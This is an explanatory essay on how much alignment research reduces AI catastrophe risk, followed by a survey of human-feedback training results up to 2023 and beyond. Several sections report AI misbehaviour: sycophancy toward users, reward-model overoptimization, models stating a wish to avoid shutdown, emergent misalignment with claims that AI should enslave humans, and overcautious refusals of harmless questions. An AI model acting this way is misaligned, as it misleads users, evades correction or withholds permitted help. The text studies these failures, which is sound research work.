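If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the grant lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points, or about 0.1% of the risk. In a field that has only $100 million, the same grant would remove about 1% of the risk.

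Using an average here would overestimate f. Raising total spending from $1 million to $1 billion takes about ten doublings, which together remove roughly half of the risk. That is an average of 0.5% per $10 million, but the next $10 million will remove only 0.1%.

Research may also make no difference at all until there is enough of it. A bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river is no use to anyone, and half an alignment method may be no better. Suppose that enough research would halve the risk and anything less would do nothing. The value of the $10 million then depends entirely on where the threshold is:

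| Assumption | f for the $10 million grant | Fall in risk if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling removes 7% of the risk | 0.10% | 0.01 points |
| Threshold at $3 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at $1.005 billion | 50% | 5 points |
| Threshold unknown, between $1 billion and $1 trillion | 0.07% | 0.007 points |

The last row is the realistic version of a threshold, because no donor knows where the threshold is. Going from $1 billion to $1 trillion takes about ten doublings. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of them, the grant has a 0.14% chance of crossing it, which would remove half of the risk. The result is close to the one for equal gains per doubling, because someone who spreads their uncertainty evenly over the doublings expects the same gain from each, in this case 5% of the original risk. The two assumptions therefore give very different results only for a donor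 who claims to know roughly where the threshold is, or who thinks that no amount of research would be enough.

### A stock of safety knowledge

These calculations ignore when the research happens. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, follows it month by month through a period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the chance of catastrophe in any month is

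**hazard = danger of the AI systems at that time × e^(−S)**

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard in every later month, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger.

The starting numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, people have a 75% chance of losing control of AI over an 18-month period, which a stricter safety regime could lower to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and picks the speed of learning that produces the 40%. At that speed, ordinary safety work halves the hazard about every eight months. Because the effectiveness of safety research is fitted to someone's judgment, the model can show what follows if that judgment is right, but not whether the research works.

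In the scenario, an AI lab initially uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. Raising this to 14.8%, which leaves less for customers, lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Nearly tripling the computing power for safety research speeds up learning by only about 36%, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doing more of the safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, lowers the risk to 51%.

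If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same early effort reduces it to 14%. So f is nearly a half, compared with about a third when the initial risk is 75%. The research cuts the hazard by the same proportion in both cases, but when the hazard is very high, a catastrophe often happens even after a large cut. A donor who revises p upwards may therefore have to revise f downwards.

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines the case where a regulator sets a maximum acceptable hazard. If the final AI system would be twice as dangerous as the limit allows, S must reach at least 0.69, which takes a minimum amount of time because knowledge grows at a limited speed. Research that leaves S below 0.69 doesn't meet the regulator's limit, but it still lowers the risk.

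Neither paper gives a donor a value of f per dollar. Gan's model has no prices and counts the services that customers lose instead of dollars. It also concerns computing power inside a leading AI lab, and a grant to a university group may have quite different effects.

### Counting researcher-years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, avoided estimating f in its 2023 models of training programmes by measuring the research produced instead of the risk removed. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes its unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten scientist-years and a PhD student's as a tenth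 of one. Work on a topic that CAIS considers ten times as relevant counts ten times as much, and research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts in two years and then works for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on topics of no relevance to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. With all the adjustments, the results for real and hypothetical programmes were:

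| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

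In CAIS's model, one scientist can produce 84 research years in a year because the model assumes someone ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness. Multiplying these gives 100 research years, which discounts reduce to 84. Such assumptions largely determine the results of these models, and CAIS says that most of them came from "a short moment of thought", followed by adjustments.

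The models estimate a, the additional share, by comparing each programme with what participants would have done otherwise. They don't estimate f, but their weight for relevance carries much of the same uncertainty, because rating one topic as ten times as relevant as another involves a judgement about how much each reduces the risk. CAIS acknowledges that switching between two plausible views of relevance can change a programme's result a thousandfold. The ranking of the programmes is more stable than the totals, so the models are more useful to a donor who has already decided to pay for training than to one still deciding whether the research is worth anything.

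They also leave out policy work, and they count a research year in full even if it speeds up AI. Converting research years into risk reduction requires an assumption like those in the previous table. If the field has built up 10,000 of these years, $1 million of undergraduate stipends adds another 340, or 3.4%. If each doubling of research years removes 7% of the risk, this addition removes about 0.35%. If the risk falls only once research reaches a threshold, and that threshold is still far away, the addition removes none.

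### Research without feedback

A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases to find out whether the nets work. Jeff Kaufman, an American software engineer and donor, argued in *Why Global Poverty?*, a 2015 talk, that research on AI risk has no such check. Researchers might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, prove theorems they think will help achieve them, and win the admiration of other mathematicians. But if they were wrong about which theorems would help, they would never find out: "Everything will still seem like it's going well." A book chapter on donors in this field, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, makes the similar point that donors get little useful feedback on strategy when harms appear only in the future.

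A 2016 reply, *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, points out that the founders of a bed-net charity also had to choose their project before they could see it work. It argues that people can reach true beliefs by careful reasoning as well as by trial and error. It imagines a driver on an empty road who sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver can change a tyre and has no medical training, but should still go to the person on the ground. That seems right, but the example works because a life matters so much more than a tyre. It shows why the stakes (L) matter but gives no evidence about how likely the driver is to help. The tyre is also a poor comparison for bed nets, which save lives.

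Kaufman later spent most of a month interviewing researchers, and in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) he distinguished two kinds of work. The first was mathematical theory about how an ideal AI should reason, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Machine learning researchers mostly doubted that such theory could advance without testing on real systems. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that if nobody could tell whether it was progress, it probably wasn't. The second was work on existing systems, such as letting them learn goals from people instead of from hand-written rules. Researchers can see whether these methods work, at least on the systems they have. Ajeya Cotra later proposed work of this second kind, in which researchers practise on models that already know more than their supervisors.

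The objection is therefore strong against pure theory and much weaker against experiments. It still applies to experiments in one way, because success with today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. For this reason, Kaufman thought in 2017 that safety research would be moderately more efficient if done later, and that the main benefit of funding it early was to have a field of trained people ready. But he believed human-level AI was still far off, and said that if it was near, work on current systems would be directly relevant. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his case for doing the research later is weaker now.

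CAIS and Gan both favour early work, CAIS because the first researchers in a field shape what others do, and Gan because early knowledge protects for longer. But Gan's main case assumes that knowledge keeps its full value as AI systems get stronger, which Kaufman doubted. Early work also loses some of its advantage if research becomes more productive as AI improves. In the model, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the 18 months before delaying it relative to customer services could be worthwhile.

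### A problem too hard for the research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a bleaker reason for thinking f is close to zero. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that an alignment method has to work on the first AI system able to kill everyone, because nobody will be around to correct a failure. Researchers can only develop the method on weaker systems, and he expected many methods that work on those to fail on more capable ones. He also argued that training a system to behave well doesn't necessarily give it the intended goals. His example was natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but didn't make people want descendants above everything else.

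His criticism of the research matters most to a donor. He thought that nearly everyone in the field chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and avoided the fatal ones. He also thought more money would not fix this, because brilliant people from other fields wouldn't know where the real difficulties were. He believed alignment was possible in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In the terms used above, he believed there was a threshold, but that it was very far away and most of the spending brought the field no closer to it.

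Paul Christiano, who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, replied in 2022 that even with only one chance at the first dangerous system, researchers can learn beforehand by studying weaker systems, which will fail in similar ways. He added that AI systems may do much of the alignment research before anyone builds one that could take over. Both replies depend on the empirical question of whether the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. Yudkowsky's list gives reasons to doubt that they do but no measurements, and he could hardly have offered any in 2022.

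Even a donor who agrees with him might find something to fund. If current methods are bound to fail, a convincing demonstration of this would be extremely valuable, because it could persuade companies and governments to stop. As of 2022, his argument hadn't convinced most alignment researchers, let alone people outside the field.

### A problem that may turn out to be easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, took the opposite view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argued that parents and governments influence people without access to their brains, while developers can read and change every number in an AI system. Training adjusts those numbers directly whenever the system does something its developers don't want. Developers can also run the same system through thousands of test situations, which no one can do with a person. They also expected models to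 learn human values early, because those values appear throughout the training text. They put the probability of an AI takeover at about 1%.

The main reply is that developers can read the numbers inside a model without knowing what they compute. Training corrects only the behaviour that developers test for and recognise as bad, and a system that knows more than its supervisors can give answers that merely look good. Also, some of the control Belrose and Pope describe comes from alignment research, such as methods for training on human feedback. If alignment turns out to be easy, that may be because people did this research. This would raise our estimate of what past grants achieved without making the next one more valuable.

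Research can still be worthwhile if the risk is only 1%. The most it could remove is one percentage point, which is hundreds of times the break-even point that Shulman and Thornley's figures give for $10 billion of research. To reject the grant because the risk is this low, a donor has to believe that companies will deal with whatever risk is left, or that the research does not help even in the cases where alignment fails.

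### Why research is worth most at intermediate difficulty

A donor doesn't have to decide which of these people is right. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, no amount of research will let people control systems much more capable than themselves.

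The following numbers are invented, but they show how the scenarios combine for a large research programme:

| Scenario | Chance that it is true | Risk without the programme | Share removed (f) | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40% | 1% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| Intermediate | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |

Weighted by the probability of each scenario, the total risk is 26.4%, and the programme lowers it by 2.2 percentage points. The intermediate scenario accounts for 90% of that reduction, although two thirds of the risk comes from the pessimistic scenario. If a donor moves 20 percentage points of probability from the intermediate scenario to the pessimistic one, the total risk rises to 40.4% and the reduction falls to 1.4 points. A survey in which researchers report a higher chance of extinction may therefore be a reason to give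 more or to give less, depending on why their estimates rose.

Multiplying the average f across the scenarios (14.2%) by the average risk gives 3.7 points, which is about 70% too high. The formula is still correct, but a donor who is unsure how hard alignment is should apply it to each scenario separately and then combine the results.

Anthropic also wants research to find out which scenario is true. In the pessimistic one, it says, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster and to raise the alarm. If governments acted on that warning, f would be larger than the 1% in the table. But Anthropic builds and sells advanced AI, so giving the warning would go against its commercial interest.

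### What would count as evidence

To test the model, we would need a quantity that Gan names, the rate at which particular safety work lowers the hazard that assessors estimate. Publications don't measure this rate, and researcher-years measure only effort. Scores on evaluation tasks don't measure it either, least of all scores that rise with general ability, like those in *Safetywashing*.

More useful evidence would start with a failure that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as a model hiding what it is doing from its supervisors. Suppose a new method makes this failure ten times rarer in a small model. That is a good start if the researchers check the result with tests they didn't use in training, since otherwise the model may only have learned to pass the test. They should then repeat the experiment on larger models. If the failure becomes five times rarer in a medium-sized model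 and only twice as rare in a large one, the method is becoming less effective on the models that need it. If the failure is still ten times rarer in the large model, there is some reason to expect the method to help with the next one.

The method must also be practical enough for developers to use, because a method that is published but never used removes no risk. A negative result doesn't solve the problem, but it can still lower risk if developers act on it. For example, a company might drop a widely used method or delay a release after researchers show that the method hides a failure instead of fixing it.

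## Training models on human feedback: gains and failures up to 2023

Human feedback training, which adjusts a model using people's judgments of its answers, was the most widely adopted product of alignment research up to 2023. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and within six years it was a common way to train AI assistants. They also measured its failures with some care, so its record is better evidence about f, the share of catastrophic risk that research removes, than that of most other alignment research.

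### Demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues trained the later versions of InstructGPT in three steps, using prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into early versions, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

The team first collected demonstrations. A contractor, called a labeller, wrote a good answer to the prompt, perhaps five short suggestions, the first being to ask for a different project. The team collected answers to about 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the answers.

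Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is faster. In the second step, labellers therefore ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Four ranked answers contain six pairs, and each pair has a winner. The team used the pairs from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a score instead of text. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

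**chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

If a specific list of career ideas scores 1.5 and a vague one scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the specific list is 73%. Training raises the scores of answers that labellers chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected, most strongly where the prediction was wrong.

The third step was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No labeller had to read them. But a reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores are unreliable for answers unlike any in that range. To keep the model close to familiar text, the team subtracted a penalty:

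**reward = score − β × log(probability now / probability before this step)**

Suppose the list of career ideas scores 2, the model has become 20 times as likely to write it, and β is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. A strange answer that the model has become a million times as likely to write would lose 1.4 points.

### Summaries and instructions

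OpenAI had tried the method on a single task two years earlier. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using almost 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote summaries that people preferred 61% of the time to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

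One Reddit post came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The summary by the model trained on demonstrations mentioned the girl and the beach but left out that he had never been on a date, which the summary by the model trained on feedback included. The larger of the two feedback models also summarized news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news, even though it was trained only on Reddit posts.

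Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered the larger model's preference rate by about five percentage points, to 65%. More seriously, the experiment doesn't show whether a model learns more from people's judgments than from good summaries written in the same number of hours. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't also collect an equal amount of human-written summaries.

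Ouyang and colleagues then extended training on human feedback from one task to almost anything customers asked for, using about 40 labellers. The labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples before the prompt, so a careful user could have got some of the improvement without new training. In tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the original group did.

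When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request it was no better than GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic it was much worse. The training had made the model follow instructions, including harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

InstructGPT also answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described theories that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It could also be too cautious, as when it would not predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspect they caused this caution by telling labellers to reward humility, which the reward model then learned to score highly.

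The training initially lowered the model's scores on several public tests of ability, a loss that researchers call an *alignment tax*. Mixing some ordinary pre-training into the third step removed most of the loss. Such losses matter for safety as well as sales, because a company under pressure may skip a method that makes its product worse.

OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT later in 2022. Training on people's preferences is still a normal stage in building a chat model, and the open models that researchers examined in 2026 had gone through it.

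### Helpful or harmless

OpenAI had put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT, while Anthropic tried to train for helpfulness and harmlessness at once. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with models that offered two replies at every turn. Some workers asked for help with something and chose the better reply, while others tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful one. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

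The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting judgments about the other. Many early versions of the assistant told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while being helpful takes skill. Their data collection made the problem worse because workers had picked the more harmful replies, which gave the assistant plenty of replies to avoid but no example of a thoughtful answer to a dangerous question. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

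Training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on standard tests, but it raised most scores for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Someone who tested only small models would have wrongly concluded that safety training makes models less capable.

The reward models overrated confident prose. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, while the other fluently explained how a candidate can win with 250 electoral votes, when the real number is 270. The reward models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. Crowdworkers had a similar weakness and often chose replies containing web addresses that did not work. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, so it is unclear whose preferences the assistant learned.

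### Written principles instead of human ratings

Later that year, Anthropic replaced the human judgments about harm with a short list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) call this list a constitution in *Constitutional AI*. It had 16 principles, many of them similar, and the researchers admit they wrote it in a fairly ad hoc way.

The method has two stages. In one of the paper's examples of the first stage, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to criticize its answer, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers fine-tune a new model on many such rewritten answers.

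The last stage is reinforcement learning, as before, except that a language model judges which of two answers is less harmful. It receives both answers and a principle, such as choosing the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and assigns a probability to each choice. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI judgments and 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness.

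Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, without a great loss of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because Anthropic told the workers to prefer a refusal with an explanation to an evasive one. The older assistant had learned from judgments that were made without that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion.

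The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models, asking directly for a rewrite without a criticism first worked about as well. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, it became harsh or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative questions.

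Bai and colleagues wanted a cheaper source of ratings, but they also hoped that AI systems could help supervise other AI systems whose behavior people may eventually be unable to judge. They warned that this also automates decisions and may make them harder to see. Their 2022 experiment tested the approach only on harms that a crowdworker could recognize. Anthropic has since used constitutions in training its Claude models.

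### Falsehoods learned from people

Pre-training trains a model to predict human text, so a model that does this well will also predict human mistakes. This goal differs from both telling the truth and winning human approval, which also differ from each other. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized version of GPT-3 answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

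The best model tested in TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person scored 94%. The 58% is generous because "no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

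These numbers don't show how often GPT-3 would have misled an ordinary user, because over half of the questions come from a draft set that Lin and colleagues tested on GPT-3, discarding those it consistently got right. The human score comes from one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access.

Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was a more promising way to make models truthful than increasing their size, and results from the following year supported them. Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback made large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test Lin and colleagues had used, and that the gain increased with model size. Ouyang and colleagues also found improvements but described them inconsistently. They wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but later called the gains small.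 The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The finding that larger models are less truthful therefore held for models that only imitate text, which developers no longer release as assistants. The test is also less reliable now, because its questions and answers have been on the internet since 2021 and a recent model may have seen them in training.

### Pushing a reward model too far

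A reward model only approximates people's judgments. The harder developers push a model towards high scores, the more its answers will score well because of errors in that approximation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that a little training against their reward model improved summaries, but a lot made them worse, until people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

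Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline. Measuring it with people would have required an enormous number of judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and defined its score as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized answers for a small model's score, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

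The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, where a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the answers a certain distance, d, from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that

**true quality = d × (α − β × d)**

where zero is the average quality without any selection. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down as d grows. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

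The table shows an invented case with α = 1. The weak reward model has β = 0.25 and the better one β = 0.15.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality, weak reward model | True quality, better reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

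With the weak reward model, quality is highest when the model picks the best of about 150 answers. The best of 60,000 is hardly better than the best of four, even though the reward model scores it much higher. A developer who looked only at that score would think the answers were still improving.

For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β × log d), so quality again rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues used it to estimate what happens if developers periodically collect fresh judgments and train a new reward model. If they divide the same total distance into k rounds, quality ends up β × d × log k higher than in a single round. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for many rounds. But it fits what Bai and colleagues found at Anthropic. When they updated their reward models and assistants about once a week, crowdworkers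 preferred the result, even when the amount of data was equal.

Several findings were encouraging. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A 6-billion-parameter model trained against the same reward model didn't exploit its errors more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although these were the only two sizes they tried. But in their experiments, the penalty meant to keep a model close to familiar text helped no more than stopping the training early.

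*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits newer methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of more preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) says that accurate laws of this kind have yet to be developed.

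Two limits of the experiment matter for the argument about catastrophe. The models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgment, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

### Flattery

In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people judging it rewarded it because they believed it was. A language model can similarly win approval by agreeing with its user, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

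In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions, which made it easy to test for many behaviours at once. They found that larger models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions back to the user, and that training on human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to avoid being shut down.

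The shutdown result is difficult to interpret. A model that picks this answer to a test question has only produced text, perhaps text that resembles how machines talk in fiction, and it may not act on that answer when someone actually switches it off. The result does show that training can change a model's answers on a subject the training was not meant to affect.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) linked flattery by AI assistants to the human preferences used in training. Five assistants consistently flattered users in four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written, flattering answer above a correct one, and optimizing for the reward model's score sometimes made answers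 less truthful. Making the reward model more accurate cannot fix this, because a model that perfectly copied people's judgments would also copy their preference for agreement.

The problem reached the public in 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main chat models, after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The same paper cites a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. OpenAI still released the update even though researchers had known about flattery for over two years, which is a reason to doubt that publishing a failure is enough to reduce it.

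Researchers still disagree about why models flatter users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery in 13 versions of open models, from the end of pre-training to release, and found two behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects, was largely absent after pre-training but present in every version that had received further training. When the user proposed an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as shaky ones. These results support the view that the later stages of training cause at least this behaviour.

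*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that models flatter to win approval. Based on patterns inside a model, it suggests that ordinary training produces something closer to conflict avoidance. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers count flattering answers without testing whether people perceive them as flattery. That is a fair objection to calling the answers flattery, but if a user talks a model into a wrong answer, the model has failed whether or not the user feels flattered.

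### Preventing a catastrophe or improving a product

A sceptic can accept all of these results and deny that they have anything to do with catastrophe. OpenAI had a model that didn't answer questions properly. It fixed the fault with a few dozen contractors and a small fraction of the original computing power, and then had a better product to sell. A fault that a company can fix so cheaply and profitably is hardly the danger that worried the donors. Ouyang and colleagues concede part of this, writing that work on current systems has the disadvantage of not directly addressing problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

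In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the method's weaknesses by whether they arise in the human judgments, the reward model, or the training of the final model. They think that better versions of the method could fix some of these weaknesses, but that others are fundamental and need different methods.

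Over-optimization looks fixable, at least for models of 2022. Developers can stop training earlier, train a larger reward model or collect new judgments. Flattery is harder to fix because people reward it. It also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, since people get worse at telling a correct answer from a convincing one. An AI system able to win approval while doing something its supervisors would hate could score perfectly in this kind of training.

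Ouyang and colleagues give several reasons for valuing the work anyway. Training real products quickly shows researchers which methods work, while earlier alignment research had mostly consisted of theory and small artificial problems. Training on human feedback is also part of several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. It is cheap and reduces performance only slightly, so developers have no strong reason to leave it out.

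Researchers who train models on human feedback learn quickly from their results, which answers Jeff Kaufman's complaint that researchers on AI risk would never find out whether they were wrong. But they mostly learn whether people like the model's answers. Labellers can report that a summary omits the main point, but not whether a model would behave differently if it had the chance to escape their control, because no model in these experiments had that chance.

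A better guide to f is whether a fix keeps working as models grow, and the record on that is mixed. The gains in truthfulness increased with model size. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and of the two models Gao and colleagues trained against them, the larger exploited them no more than the smaller. These results should mildly surprise anyone who expects alignment methods to fail as soon as models get bigger. But flattery persisted in 2025 and 2026, in models far more capable than those of 2022.

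Another reason for caution is that the effects of training spread beyond the training examples. This was useful in InstructGPT, released in 2022, which could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code even though over 96% of its data was in English. But the effects of harmful training can spread too. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or claimed that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained it to do either. Developers can detect this result by asking the model a few questions, but they did not know in advance that a narrow fault in the data could have such broad effects.

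If a donor had funded InstructGPT to reduce the risk of catastrophe, most of the benefit would have had to come from later methods that build on it. Those methods will work only if someone finds a better way to judge answers than asking people which one they like. The donor would also have had to subtract any harm the research did by speeding up AI development, and to ask how much of the research OpenAI would have done without the money.

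## Supervising models that know more than their supervisors

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise an AI on tasks they cannot judge well on their own. Until about 2020 these methods were mostly theory, because people could still judge nearly everything language models wrote. Ajeya Cotra argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that GPT-3 had changed this and that researchers could start practising.

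Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3's training text contained a lot about symptoms and remedies, so the model could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But it had only learned to continue text, so it might answer a medical question the way a random internet user would. The person asking couldn't tell whether the model could have given a better answer. Cotra saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising systems that are better than people at almost everything, at a stage when mistakes would not yet be catastrophic.

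Some very capable systems don't offer this kind of practice. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any human, but a simple program can check who won, so its developers never had to rely on human judgment. Cotra wanted tasks with no such check, like giving advice or writing stories. She also excluded projects that make a model larger, because the aim was to get more out of existing models.

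Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote that she was not speaking for it. The organisation was very uncertain whether to prioritise this work, and she said it was not seeking grant applications on the topic. The post is therefore not evidence that a large donor had accepted her argument.

### Keeping the experts out of the training

Researchers can't tell whether a method of supervision works if nobody in the experiment knows the right answers. Cotra proposed picking a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, an arrangement she called *sandwiching*.

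One example is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages first train a model to translate, which sets the standard. Then people who speak only one of the languages, and have at most a dictionary for the other, try to train the model equally well. They can ask the model to explain a phrase, split a long text among themselves, or compare several versions. The bilingual group doesn't help them and returns only to mark the result. If the second group matches the first, its method has made up for the missing expertise.

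John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, liked this idea but was pessimistic about the rest of the proposal. He expected any project that measures success only by human feedback to produce answers that look good without being good. He thought such projects would also make the most impressive demonstrations, because investors and engineers are human judges too. He gave 80% odds that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects without a major conceptual advance.

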